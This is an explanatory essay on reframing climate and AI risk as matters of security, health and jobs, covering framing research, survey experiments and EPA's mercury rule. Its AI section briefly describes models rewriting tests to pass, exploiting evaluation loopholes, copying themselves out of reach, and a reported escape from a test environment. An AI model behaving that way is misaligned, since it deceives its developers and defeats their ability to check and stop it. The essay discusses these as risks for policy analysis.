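# Reframing climate and AI risk around security, health and jobs

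## What it means to reframe a risk, and how to tell whether it is still assessed

Reframing a risk means giving people a different reason to act on it. Campaigners and politicians have often done this with climate change, arguing for wind farms and cleaner power stations on the grounds that they create jobs, protect people's health or reduce the need for imported fuel. Some governments now do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI), explaining their work on its dangers in terms of national security, chemical and biological weapons or economic opportunity.

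A new reason to act on a risk can persuade people whom the old reason did not, but it can also lead people to stop assessing the original risk. Whether a reframing won lasting support is therefore a separate question from whether anyone went on assessing the original risk. Assessment here means an organised expert judgement of a risk for governments. It may be a report on the evidence, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, or a test of one particular AI model. For climate change, the original risk is warming and the damage it does. For AI, it is that systems will behave in ways nobody intended and that people will be unable to stop them.

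### Frames and co-benefits

A frame is the reason someone gives for caring about a problem or a policy, as distinct from the policy's content. Two ministers can propose the same coal tax but frame it differently, one as a way to slow warming and the other as a way to pay down debt. In *Communicating Climate Change*, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet (2009) describes frames more fully as storylines about why something is a problem, who is responsible and what to do about it. He adds that opposing sides can use the same frame. American conservatives had long opposed climate measures on economic grounds, warning that Americans would bear an unfair burden if China and India stayed out of international agreements. Environmental advocates later made their own economic argument, that clean energy could revive the economy.

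They had good reason to look for something new. In a December 2008 poll that Nisbet cites, 1 percent of Americans named climate change or the environment as the top priority for the incoming president and Congress, against more than 40 percent for the economy. A month later, climate change ranked last among 20 policy problems, with 30 percent calling it a top priority. Nisbet argues that this is partly because warming, unlike an oil spill, has no single place or picture attached to it, and partly because belief in it had become a mark of party membership. Talking about health makes the risk feel less distant, because it replaces the remote Arctic with asthma and heat stroke in the listener's own city.

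Nisbet said any reframing must stay true to the underlying science, which is harder than it sounds. In one of his examples, advocates promoted petrol substitutes made from corn as good for the economy and the climate. Researchers then found that the extra farmland would raise emissions and food prices. People who had backed corn ethanol for the sake of farm incomes could still back it despite these findings. His polls show that climate change ranked low with the public, but they can't show whether a different argument would have raised its ranking. He called for experiments to test this, and researchers have since run them.

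Many of the newer climate arguments rest on co-benefits, gains other than reduced climate change that come from the same measure. The standard example is cleaner air from burning less coal. The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, part of its 2022 report on cutting emissions, defines the term more broadly as a positive effect that a measure aimed at one objective has on another. Under that definition, the main objective can be slowing climate change or something else. Alfredsson's *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy* accordingly separates the side gains of policies that aim to cut greenhouse gases from those of policies with other aims. If a city closes a coal plant to clean the air, for example, the lower greenhouse gas emissions are the co-benefit, but the city might have chosen to filter the plant's smoke instead, which would not have cut those emissions.

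That difference in aim is close to the one between an added frame and a replacement frame. An added frame gives a further reason beside the original risk, as when a health minister argues that closing a coal plant will slow warming and prevent asthma attacks. A replacement frame takes the original risk's place, as when an energy minister argues for offshore wind purely as protection against foreign gas suppliers and never mentions the climate. Both ministers may want the same wind farm this year. But the IPCC defines energy security as an adequate, stable and predictable supply, with no reference to emissions, and a country with its own coal can get that by mining it. Someone who holds only the replacement reason has no ground for refusing a cheaper route to the new goal once one appears.

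### Security as a special kind of frame

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to the state, which can justify urgency, exceptional powers and secrecy. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the political scientist Ole Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, like a promise. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a general method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which distinguishes securitisation from politicisation. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

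On the 1998 account, an official can't turn an issue into a security issue alone, because an audience has to accept it as one. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the later research, finds this part of the theory underdeveloped. Critics have asked which audience matters and how anyone could tell that it has accepted. One of the review's cases is Tony Blair's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which had Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. A reframed policy can likewise win a vote in the legislature with little enthusiasm outside it.

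Scholars were already arguing after the Cold War about whether to call the environment a security issue. The case in favour, which Wæver takes from Buzan, is that the label mobilises people and signals priority for a problem that may need unprecedented measures. Wæver opposes the label because, he argues, security has always been about one will trying to override another, and nobody degrades the environment to defeat an enemy. He cites Richard Moss, who thought the centralised response suited to an armed attack would work badly for most environmental problems. Wæver also worries that the habit of looking for threats abroad draws attention away from a country's own pollution. Buzan came to prefer treating the environment as an economic issue, so that producers and consumers would have to count the damage in their costs.

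These predictions are drawn from the history of a word, and nobody in that debate had measured how the label affected environmental policy. Wæver does give one example of security language replacing other ways of discussing an issue. Elizabeth Ferris had observed that Europeans used to discuss immigration mainly as a humanitarian or domestic economic question, and that talk of security threats was displacing both.

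### Who does the reframing

Advocates are usually the ones who reframe climate risk. Al Gore's WE campaign, launched in 2008, ran television spots about job creation in which actors played ranchers, construction workers and car workers. Whether or not such a campaign succeeds, the people running it have no authority over the scientists who estimate how fast the planet is warming.

AI risk is usually reframed by a government, which often also employs the people who assess it. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart was renamed that June. A ministry that changes an office's purpose can also change its budget, hiring and publication rules. Governments have reframed climate risk too, and Barack Obama's administration promoted "green jobs" as readily as any campaigner did. Still, reframing by a government puts the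 assessment itself at risk in a way that an advertisement doesn't.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

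Misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI system to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a piece of software until it passes its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead, even though nobody involved wished any harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a related behaviour as increasingly common, in which models can tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations meant to measure them.

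Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts it. The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), has a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". For example, a system might copy itself onto servers in several countries, leaving its developer unable to find all the copies or shut them down.

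The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), names misalignment as one possible source of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 allows for loss of control through misuse, when someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control. It also allows for a passive kind, in which the system resists nobody. One can imagine a tax office that has handed so many decisions to software that no employee could take them back. Many cases of misalignment don't lead to loss of control; the programmer with the rewritten tests, for example, can undo the change.

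Wæver's point about wills applies more readily to AI misuse than to misalignment. A person who wants to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help is the kind of adversary that police and intelligence services already deal with. When a system built by a respected domestic company misbehaves because of a flaw in its training, there is no adversary. In theory, a security frame would therefore cover misuse easily and have trouble with misalignment, but the conduct of actual offices could refute this expectation.

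### Four checks of substance

A name is weak evidence about what an office does. Four checks give a better picture of whether a risk still gets serious attention.

| Check | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Does the remit mention the risk? | Statutes, charters, mission statements |
| Studied | Do people with time and money work on it? | Teams, budgets, job advertisements, research agendas |
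| Reported | Can the public read the findings? | Published assessments and test results |
| Used | Do the findings affect decisions? | A delayed release, a tightened rule, a refused permit |

A hypothetical Dam Safety Office employs engineers to inspect old concrete. After an attack on a dam abroad, the government renames it the Dam Security Office and tells it to concentrate on sabotage. The new charter still mentions structural failure, so the original risk passes the first check. But 38 of the 40 staff now work on fences and computer networks, and the two remaining engineers have no money to drill samples, so almost nobody studies the risk. The charter could just as easily drop structural failure while a dozen engineers go on drilling under a budget line marked "resilience".

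Suppose the engineers find a crack. The office might classify the finding to keep saboteurs from learning where the crack is, and the minister might lower the water that afternoon. The finding is then used without being public. Or the office might publish the finding, and the minister might keep the reservoir full anyway because the electricity sells well. If the engineers drill properly and find sound concrete, the risk still passes the second check, because the checks measure attention to a risk, and a careful study may conclude that the risk is small.

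Outsiders who can't read a classified programme's findings usually can't tell whether anyone acted on them either, so the answer to the second and fourth checks is often "unknown".

The first check, whether the risk is still named in writing, is the easiest to pass. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading AI developers should identify and report, and that the EU's code treats it as a systemic risk to assess and mitigate. How much these provisions achieve depends on what the term covers. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails technically counts. An office could therefore keep loss of control in its remit, test only guardrails, and never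 examine whether a system would resist being shut down.

### Two expectations

People who follow these changes disagree about how reframing affects the work over time. On the hopeful view, it lets the work continue under another name. An unpopular programme may lose its funding and have to stop its research if it keeps its old title. Under a new title, it keeps its staff, its equipment and its access to the companies or power stations it examines. Much of the work may serve both the old and new purposes, since closing a coal plant ends its emissions of both soot and carbon dioxide. Officials can also have private reasons for changing the vocabulary while fully intending to continue the same work.

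The pessimistic view is that an office's name eventually determines what work it does. Wæver makes the general argument that once an issue is labelled a security issue, people tend to think in terms of threats, defences and state-centred solutions. In an office, this would happen slowly and without anyone ordering it. The new name would attract applicants with different training, and ministers would ask about progress on the goal they announced. When money ran short, a manager would cut the project that was hardest to explain under the new name.

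The two views predict much the same thing for the first year, while the old staff are still there, so an early look at a renamed office can't settle much. Their predictions differ later, at the second budget or after the founding team has left. They also differ wherever a measure that serves the new reason stops serving the old one. For example, a filter that catches soot but not carbon dioxide improves public health without helping the climate. For AI, the corresponding worry is a test that shows whether a model can help a chemist make a poison, but not what the model would do unasked.

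## Survey experiments on health, jobs and security arguments for climate policy

People who are hopeful about reframing assume that the new reason will win others over. Researchers have tested this assumption for climate policy with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read different arguments for the same policy, then ask everyone how much they support it. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so any sizeable difference in their answers should come from the argument.

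Most of these experiments find that new arguments have little effect on average support for climate policy, though a few find that health arguments raise it modestly. In the largest European test, an energy security argument gained support among some people and lost about as much among others. Support has risen more clearly when researchers changed the policy itself.

### Early American tests

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,675 Americans. Each participant read a text that gave one of four justifications for cutting greenhouse gases: reducing climate risk, encouraging innovation and green jobs, building stronger communities, or improving health. Participants then answered questions about government policy, their own behaviour and their willingness to get involved as citizens. The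 average effects were very weak, and none was large enough to rule out chance. The alternative justifications also failed to persuade people who doubted that climate change was serious, although these people were their natural audience. In the first experiment, doubters' support for policy seemed to fall, though chance could explain that too.

Part of Bernauer and McGrath's work repeated a 2012 study by Bain and colleagues, which had reported that talk of technological progress and a more considerate society engaged climate sceptics better than talk of climate risk. Bernauer and McGrath reused much of the wording but could not reproduce the effect. They think survey participants arrive "pre-treated", having already heard years of claims about climate change from sources they chose, so one more paragraph changes little. If so, framing should work best on people who know little about a subject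 or have weak views on it.

They also recommend that policymakers keep climate risk as the main justification until someone shows that the other benefits raise support. Time, money and public attention are limited, and a campaign built on other benefits could take them away from the argument from climate risk.

In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) tested arguments for climate policy with and without opposing claims, which people also hear in real debates. In early 2014 they paid 1,591 Americans on an online job site 50 cents each to read one of ten invented news articles. A neutral article mentioned a recent IPCC report and calls to cut emissions. Four others added about 300 words on why cuts would be good for the economy, national security, the stewardship of God's creation or public health. Each of the five appeared with and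 without 142 words of common claims denying climate change.

Readers of the economic article rated the effect of emission cuts on the economy 1.16 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than readers of the neutral article. The security article raised ratings for national security by 1.00 point. When readers then saw the denial text, these gains fell to 0.83 and 0.66. The health article's smaller gain of 0.36 fell to 0.21, which could be due to chance. The religious article had no clear effect on its own. When paired with the denial text, it had a clear effect only among people with no religion, which the researchers suspect is a fluke of their sample.

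The large gains are less impressive than they look because people were agreeing with arguments they had just read, such as a 300-word article on how emission cuts help the economy. Readers could accept the new reason without becoming more worried about warming. None of the four articles raised people's belief in climate change, their trust in climate science or their awareness of the consequences, and only the economic one raised support for cutting emissions.

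The denial text did shift all of these general views. McCright and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.76 for support for emission cuts, but this applies to someone who scores zero on an ideology scale that runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The model adds 0.12 for each step up the scale, so the estimated loss of support is 0.64 points for an extremely conservative reader, 0.28 for a moderate and roughly nothing for an extremely liberal one. The sample was more liberal and better educated than the country, so the average effect on Americans may have been larger.

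### Health arguments and the fit between reason and policy

Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, offer broader evidence for health arguments. In October 2020 they ran a conjoint experiment with 7,512 people in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw five pairs of short messages about climate change and each time picked the message that would make them more likely to support climate policies. A computer assembled each message at random, combining an opportunity or a threat, a theme (the economy, the environment, health or migration), a scale (from "you personally" to the world) and a date. The researchers then counted how often people chose messages with each feature.

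Respondents chose environmental messages in more than half of comparisons in all five countries, and health messages in more than half everywhere but Germany. An economic theme made no detectable difference, and respondents in every country chose migration messages less than half the time. Among people unconcerned about climate change, who made up a quarter of the American sample and a smaller share elsewhere, messages about health and opportunity did better than average. Unconcerned Americans also favoured economic messages and were put off by environmental ones.

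Every pair in this design has one winner, so the four themes' winning rates must average about 50 percent. If migration messages won only 41 percent of the time, for example, the other three themes would average 53 percent even if people had no preference among them. Some of the apparent gain for health may therefore reflect the unpopularity of migration. Dasandi and colleagues point out other limits. Participants could not reject both messages, they were judging what would persuade them, and the survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when health was a widespread concern. The environment, the traditional reason for climate policy, was the only theme that won in all five countries.

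Walker, Kurz and Russel (2018), in *Towards an understanding of when non-climate frames can generate public support*, asked when giving people a reason other than climate change increases their support for climate policy. They distinguish "alternate benefit" frames, which leave climate change out, from "co-benefit" frames, which mention both climate change and the other reason. These correspond to replacement and added frames, respectively.

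In the first study, 240 students at the University of Exeter read about a package of measures to reduce car use, including congestion charges and higher fuel prices. Some articles gave only climate change or only public health as the reason. The others gave both and differed only in which came first. Students supported the measures somewhat more when health came first or stood alone than when climate change did (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the order of reasons had no effect). Whether the article gave one reason or two made no detectable difference. It seems that articles can put health first and still mention climate change without losing support, although 240 students are too few to rule out a modest advantage for giving either one reason or two.

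The second study, with 59 students, tested whether the reason given for a policy had to suit that policy. In a pilot, people thought a lower speed limit would help public health, by preventing accidents, more than the climate, and that a higher fuel price would help the climate more than public health. Average support for the speed limit was 4.51 out of 7 with the health reason and 3.81 with the climate reason. Support for the fuel price was 3.26 with the health reason and 3.58 with the climate reason. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the reversal between the two policies was (p = 0.036).

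In the third study, 80 people in a London park read about a plan to double renewable energy. Average support was 0.42 points lower among those who read that it would tackle rising energy prices than among those who read that it would tackle climate change, a gap that chance could explain. The price argument was meant to appeal to people's financial interests, but it didn't make them expect more personal benefit. They also found it a less believable reason for building wind farms, and Walker and colleagues attribute part of the lower support to that doubt. The samples are small and mostly students, so these results offer a plausible explanation of other researchers' findings rather than firm estimates.

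### Energy security against climate in six European countries

The most informative test of a security argument is by Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*. They surveyed 12,325 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Half read an introduction about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and high energy prices, which concluded that securing the energy supply was important. The other half read about floods, droughts, food shortages and high food prices, and about the importance of avoiding future climate change. Everyone then rated the same three EU proposals from 1 to 7: raising renewables to about 45 percent of energy supply, improving energy efficiency by about 12 percent, and setting a minimum energy tax on heating and transport.

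Before collecting the results, the researchers registered a prediction that the energy security introduction would win more support than the climate one. Average support was 4.79 with energy security and 4.76 with climate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.322). The sample was big enough to show that any overall advantage is tiny. The regression estimates it at 0.03 points, and the upper end of the margin of error is only about 0.07.

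The average hides differences between people. Lindahl and colleagues also asked which of several crises had most changed how people saw their future, and grouped respondents by their first choice: climate, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis it caused, Covid-19 (which the paper labels "health"), immigration, or the global financial crisis ("economy").

The regression table that gives the effects for each group uses the health group and the energy introduction as its baseline. The first line, −0.0007 for the climate introduction, is therefore the effect on the health group, although the paper's text describes it as the average for everyone. Adding another group's interaction term to this figure gives the effect on that group. The climate introduction raised support by about 0.24 points (−0.0007 + 0.2421) in the climate group, the people most affected by the climate crisis, and lowered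 it by about 0.32 points (−0.0007 − 0.3152) in the economy group, those most affected by the financial crisis.

These effects can nearly vanish in the average, as a formula in the paper shows:

average effect = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × effect on that group)

A climate argument could change the answers of almost two-thirds of the sample and still barely move the average. In a hypothetical case, the argument raises support by 0.30 in the climate group, lowers it by 0.20 in the immigration group and by 0.15 in the economy group, and has no effect on anyone else. Using the groups' actual shares of the sample, which are 24.2, 19.9 and 21.3 percent, the average effect would be (0.242 × 0.30) − (0.199 × 0.20) − (0.213 × 0.15) = 0.0726 − 0.0398 − 0.0320, or about +0.001.

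The same sum with the estimated effects gives the paper's own average:

| Crisis ranked first | Share of sample | Effect of climate introduction | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24.2% | +0.2414 | +0.0584 |
| Energy and the war in Ukraine | 17.4% | +0.0921 | +0.0160 |
| Health | 17.2% | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | −0.1733 | −0.0345 |
| Economy | 21.3% | −0.3160 | −0.0673 |
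| Everyone | 100% | | −0.0275 |

The overall result depends on the size of each group in a country. In Poland, the economy group makes up 31 percent of the sample and the climate group 18 percent. If the effects in the table held there too, the climate introduction would lower average support by about 0.08 points. In France, where the economy group is 13 percent of the sample, the gains and losses would almost exactly cancel out.

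The paper also reports that, among people who read the climate introduction, average support was 5.56 in the climate group and 4.53 among everyone else. This gap is not a framing effect, because both groups read the same text. People who name climate as their main crisis tend to support renewable energy whatever the introduction says, and the crisis they named was not randomly assigned. The introduction's effect on the climate group is the 0.24 in the table, less than a quarter of the gap.

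Lindahl and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the argument matches a person's main worry. That explanation fits the climate group well but the energy group badly, because the energy group should have preferred the energy introduction and, if anything, leaned slightly towards the climate one. They also don't report whether people ranked the crises before or after reading the introduction. If it was after, the introduction could have influenced the ranking. The economy group made up 22.4 percent of those who read about energy and 20.2 percent of those who read about climate, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Some of the group differences may therefore come from people changing groups.

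Even so, Hunt and Hillis (2025) found similar divisions among American farmers in *The appeal of climate program framing depends on climate beliefs*. In their conjoint experiment with 853 agricultural producers, advertising co-benefits made climate programmes more popular overall, especially when the benefits were economic. But it did not increase the programmes' appeal to the most sceptical producers, and the most concerned responded more strongly to direct climate benefits.

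The European result suggests that replacing the climate argument with an energy security one may increase support among people worried about the economy or immigration but weaken it among those who care most about warming. The second group would be the most likely to object if a government stopped assessing warming. No participant read both arguments together, so the experiment can't show whether adding the security argument to the climate one would have kept both groups' support.

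### Changing the policy instead of the argument

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested the effect of changing a policy's contents, which people often confuse with changing its framing. In the summer of 2019 they asked 2,476 Americans to choose between packages of measures. A package might combine a carbon tax with a job guarantee, at a stated cost to the household and the government.

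Adding a job guarantee made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package. Unionised clean energy jobs added 10 points, retraining for fossil fuel workers 6, affordable housing 11 and a $15 minimum wage 9. Raising the monthly increase in a household's energy bill from $10 to $35 made people 12 points less likely to choose a package, and raising it to $55 made them 21 points less likely. A job guarantee would roughly offset the effect of going from $10 to $35.

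These figures describe choices between two packages, so a gain of 12 points doesn't mean that 12 percent more Americans would back a climate law. Some people may also have chosen a package for its housing despite disliking the carbon tax. The comparison with the framing experiments is still useful, because a text about green jobs only describes jobs as a side effect of a policy, which readers may doubt, while a job guarantee makes the jobs part of the policy.

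The additions also changed who supported the policy. Government-run health insurance and free college tuition raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, while Bergquist and colleagues found no strong evidence that the jobs measures reduced Republican support. In a second experiment, a plan to close coal plants by 2030 gained about 9 points among Democrats and lost about 9 among Republicans. These effects offset each other, much as the European group effects had.

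### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because the researchers compared and measured different things. McCright and colleagues compared an argument for action with a neutral text, Lindahl and colleagues compared one argument with another, and Dasandi and colleagues tested several messages against each other. A health message can be more persuasive than a migration message without being more persuasive than a plain description of the policy. People can also agree that emission cuts are good for the economy without wanting the cuts.

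An argument's effect also depends on the policy. In McCright and colleagues' summary of Lockwood's 2011 British experiment, an energy security argument raised support for renewable energy but not for efficiency rules or for climate aid to poorer countries. An economic argument lowered support for renewables, probably because people expected the jobs to go abroad. Walker and colleagues' idea of fit would explain the security result, since a wind farm at home replaces imported gas in an obvious way and foreign aid doesn't.

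Small samples add noise, so an experiment with 59 students will usually miss a small effect and probably exaggerate any it finds. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that many studies with null results are never published. If so, the published record makes framing look more effective than it is. The best guess from this evidence is that changing the stated reason for a climate policy changes average support little or not at all, with larger effects in particular groups and for policies that plainly serve the new reason.

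### What a single survey can't show

Participants in these experiments read a short text once and answered questions within minutes. None of the experiments followed them over time, so the results can't show whether an effect would last a week or survive an election campaign in which opponents also advertise. The denial text in McCright and colleagues' experiment is milder than the opposition a real policy faces. Participants could also support a policy such as a fuel tax without having to pay for it.

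Support can change again once a law exists. Bergquist and colleagues note that how a policy distributes costs and benefits may strengthen or weaken support for it. A factory worker whose job depends on a tax credit might defend the policy, while a homeowner who dislikes the nearby turbines might turn against the whole programme. Laws such as the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, are a better test of this effect than questionnaires.

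None of these researchers tested whether people who support a policy only for a replacement reason would abandon it once a cheaper way to reach the new goal appeared. Lindahl and colleagues gave both groups the same policies and no alternative, so their experiment measures how many people accept a reason but doesn't show what they would do if that reason no longer supported cutting emissions.

### Tests of messages about AI

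No published experiment appears to have compared misuse, national security and loss of control as arguments for AI policy, though existing experiments cover related questions.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the danger of human extinction, came last in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. They also cite polls in which about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about loss of control, so the problem is more that the risk doesn't move people to act than that they dismiss it.

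They hope worry about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. The message test can't confirm this. A parent frightened by what a chatbot said to a child might be satisfied with an age limit, which would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

A concrete event may make the original risk easier to believe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, persuaded many liberals but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that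 had escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Listeners who might otherwise have dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering found it plausible.

This is weak evidence, because Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores, and it changed other lines of the script at the same time. Still, the account counts somewhat against the advice to avoid the subject. In the first round, people also backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so support for a policy does not always depend on belief in the risk.

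In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Zurich researchers Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people dramatic warnings about AI and measured their concern about its present-day problems. That concern stayed high, which counts against the fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The three experiments had over 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. The reverse possibility, that constant talk of hackers and bioweapons makes people forget about misalignment, remains untested.

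If Bernauer and McGrath are right about pre-treatment, arguments about AI should have larger effects than arguments about climate, because fewer people have settled views about AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public had such a poor grasp of what AI is or how it works that the institute ran a pilot survey on how to define it before starting its experiments.

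Arguments about economic or environmental opportunity can also work differently for AI than for climate policy. The promise of jobs is a reason to adopt climate policy, but with AI the promised benefits usually come from the technology that the policy would restrain. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages about AI's benefits for the environment made people more willing to subsidise its use and less willing to regulate it.

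## Health benefits in IPCC reports and US air pollution rules

Health gains can help a climate policy even if health messages persuade few voters, because experts and officials count those gains when they estimate the policy's value. The IPCC has counted them in its research reviews for more than twenty years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has counted them in binding rules for power companies and carmakers, where including or omitting a health gain can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile.

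### From ancillary benefits to co-benefits

The IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001, distinguished "ancillary benefits", which were side effects of policies aimed only at climate change, from "co-benefits", which came from policies that governments adopt for several reasons. By the fifth assessment, in 2014, the volume on cutting emissions used the phrase "co-benefits and adverse side-effects", because some climate measures also do harm. Diesel cars, for example, emit less carbon dioxide per mile than petrol cars, but older ones emit far more soot.

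The panel's claims about health also grew stronger. In 2007, it judged that the health gains from cleaner air could offset a substantial fraction of the cost of cutting emissions. In its 2022 report, it concluded with medium confidence that the economic value of these gains can be of the same order of magnitude as the cost, and potentially larger. That value excludes the benefits of limiting warming, so cleaner air alone might roughly cover the cost of cutting emissions. The health gains also arrive within a few years and mostly in the country that makes the cuts, while the climate benefits come later and are spread across the world.

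The result depends heavily on the monetary value researchers assign to a life saved and on how dirty they assume the air would be without a climate policy. If a country is going to put filters on its coal plants anyway, closing the plants saves fewer lives.

The IPCC added health as a frame alongside the risk of climate change itself. Its three groups of authors assess the physical science, the effects on people and nature, and ways of cutting emissions. The health figures above come from the third group, and the other two carried on as before. The 2021 physical science volume narrowed the estimate of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, and a volume on the effects on people and nature followed in 2022. The panel therefore still named the original risk, studied it and reported on it publicly, though it has no power over whether governments use the findings.

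### How a regulator values cleaner air

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and EPA has long expressed both in dollars where it could. For fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, the calculation has four steps. Analysts estimate how many tons of pollution a rule will prevent. They then model how much cleaner the air will be and where, use health studies to estimate how many deaths that will prevent, and multiply the deaths by a dollar value. The third step is roughly:

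deaths avoided = deaths per year × change in death rate per unit of pollution × fall in pollution

In a hypothetical region with 100,000 deaths a year, a rule lowers fine particles by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. If each microgram raises the death rate by 0.6 percent, the rule prevents about 100,000 × 0.006 × 0.5 = 300 deaths a year. At $9 million per death prevented, the benefit is $2.7 billion a year.

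The $9 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death. With values this large, a small improvement in the air that many people breathe can outweigh everything else in the analysis.

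This calculation does not depend on why the agency wrote the rule. Equipment installed to remove one pollutant often removes another, and analysts can value both reductions.

### The mercury rule

The best-known example is the EPA's December 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Mercury from coal smoke settles in lakes and rivers and builds up in fish. A pregnant woman who eats the fish can pass the mercury to her child, and it may damage the child's brain. To meet the rule's limits on toxic gases, many companies had to install scrubbers, which spray a chemical into the smoke. Scrubbers also remove sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine particles in the air.

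EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, and *EPA's Utility MACT* (McCarthy, 2012) ranked it among the most expensive the agency had ever issued. The agency could put a dollar value on only one benefit of lower mercury emissions, worth $4 million to $6 million a year. Children would lose fewer IQ points, and so earn more over their lifetimes, because the freshwater fish their families ate would contain less mercury. Reducing fine particles accounted for $36 billion to $89 billion in annual benefits, based on 4,200 to 11,000 fewer early deaths a year. A small gain from lower carbon dioxide emissions brought the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

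| | Mercury only | All benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits per year | $0.004–0.006 billion | $37–90 billion |
| Costs per year | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Benefits minus costs | about −$9.6 billion | about +$27 to +$80 billion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | about a twentieth of a cent | about $4 to $9 |

The benefits would still cover the costs if particles did only about 27 percent of the harm in EPA's low estimate (0.27 × $36 billion = $9.7 billion). Without the particles, no plausible adjustment to the $4 million to $6 million would bring the benefits close to the costs.

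EPA was open about the source of the benefits in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011), where "Health Co-Benefits" is the first heading under the key findings. The agency was less explicit with the public. In its fact sheet *Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2015), it introduced a rule on toxic pollution by promising to save thousands of lives and prevent more than 100,000 heart and asthma attacks a year, though most of those gains would come from reducing fine particles.

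The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, lets EPA regulate toxic emissions from power plants only if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before making that finding. The majority noted that the costs were between 1,600 and 2,400 times the measurable benefits of cutting toxic pollutants, but it left open whether the agency could also count the benefits of reducing fine particles. The Obama administration considered the costs and reaffirmed the finding in 2016.

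Four years later, the Trump administration reversed it. EPA's *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020), a memo comparing the rule's costs and benefits, used the 2011 analysis. The agency gave the benefits of reducing particles little weight because this part of the law was about a different pollutant. It compared costs of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion with benefits of $4 million to $6 million and concluded that regulating was not appropriate. The agency reached a different conclusion because it changed which benefits it counted, not because the science of particles had changed.

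In 2023, the Biden administration restored the original finding. It gave weight to harms from mercury and other toxic pollutants that nobody had been able to value in dollars, and to evidence that companies had spent much less than EPA had predicted. It treated a formal cost-benefit comparison that included the particles as a supporting argument. The case for the rule had therefore moved back towards the toxic pollutants it was written to control.

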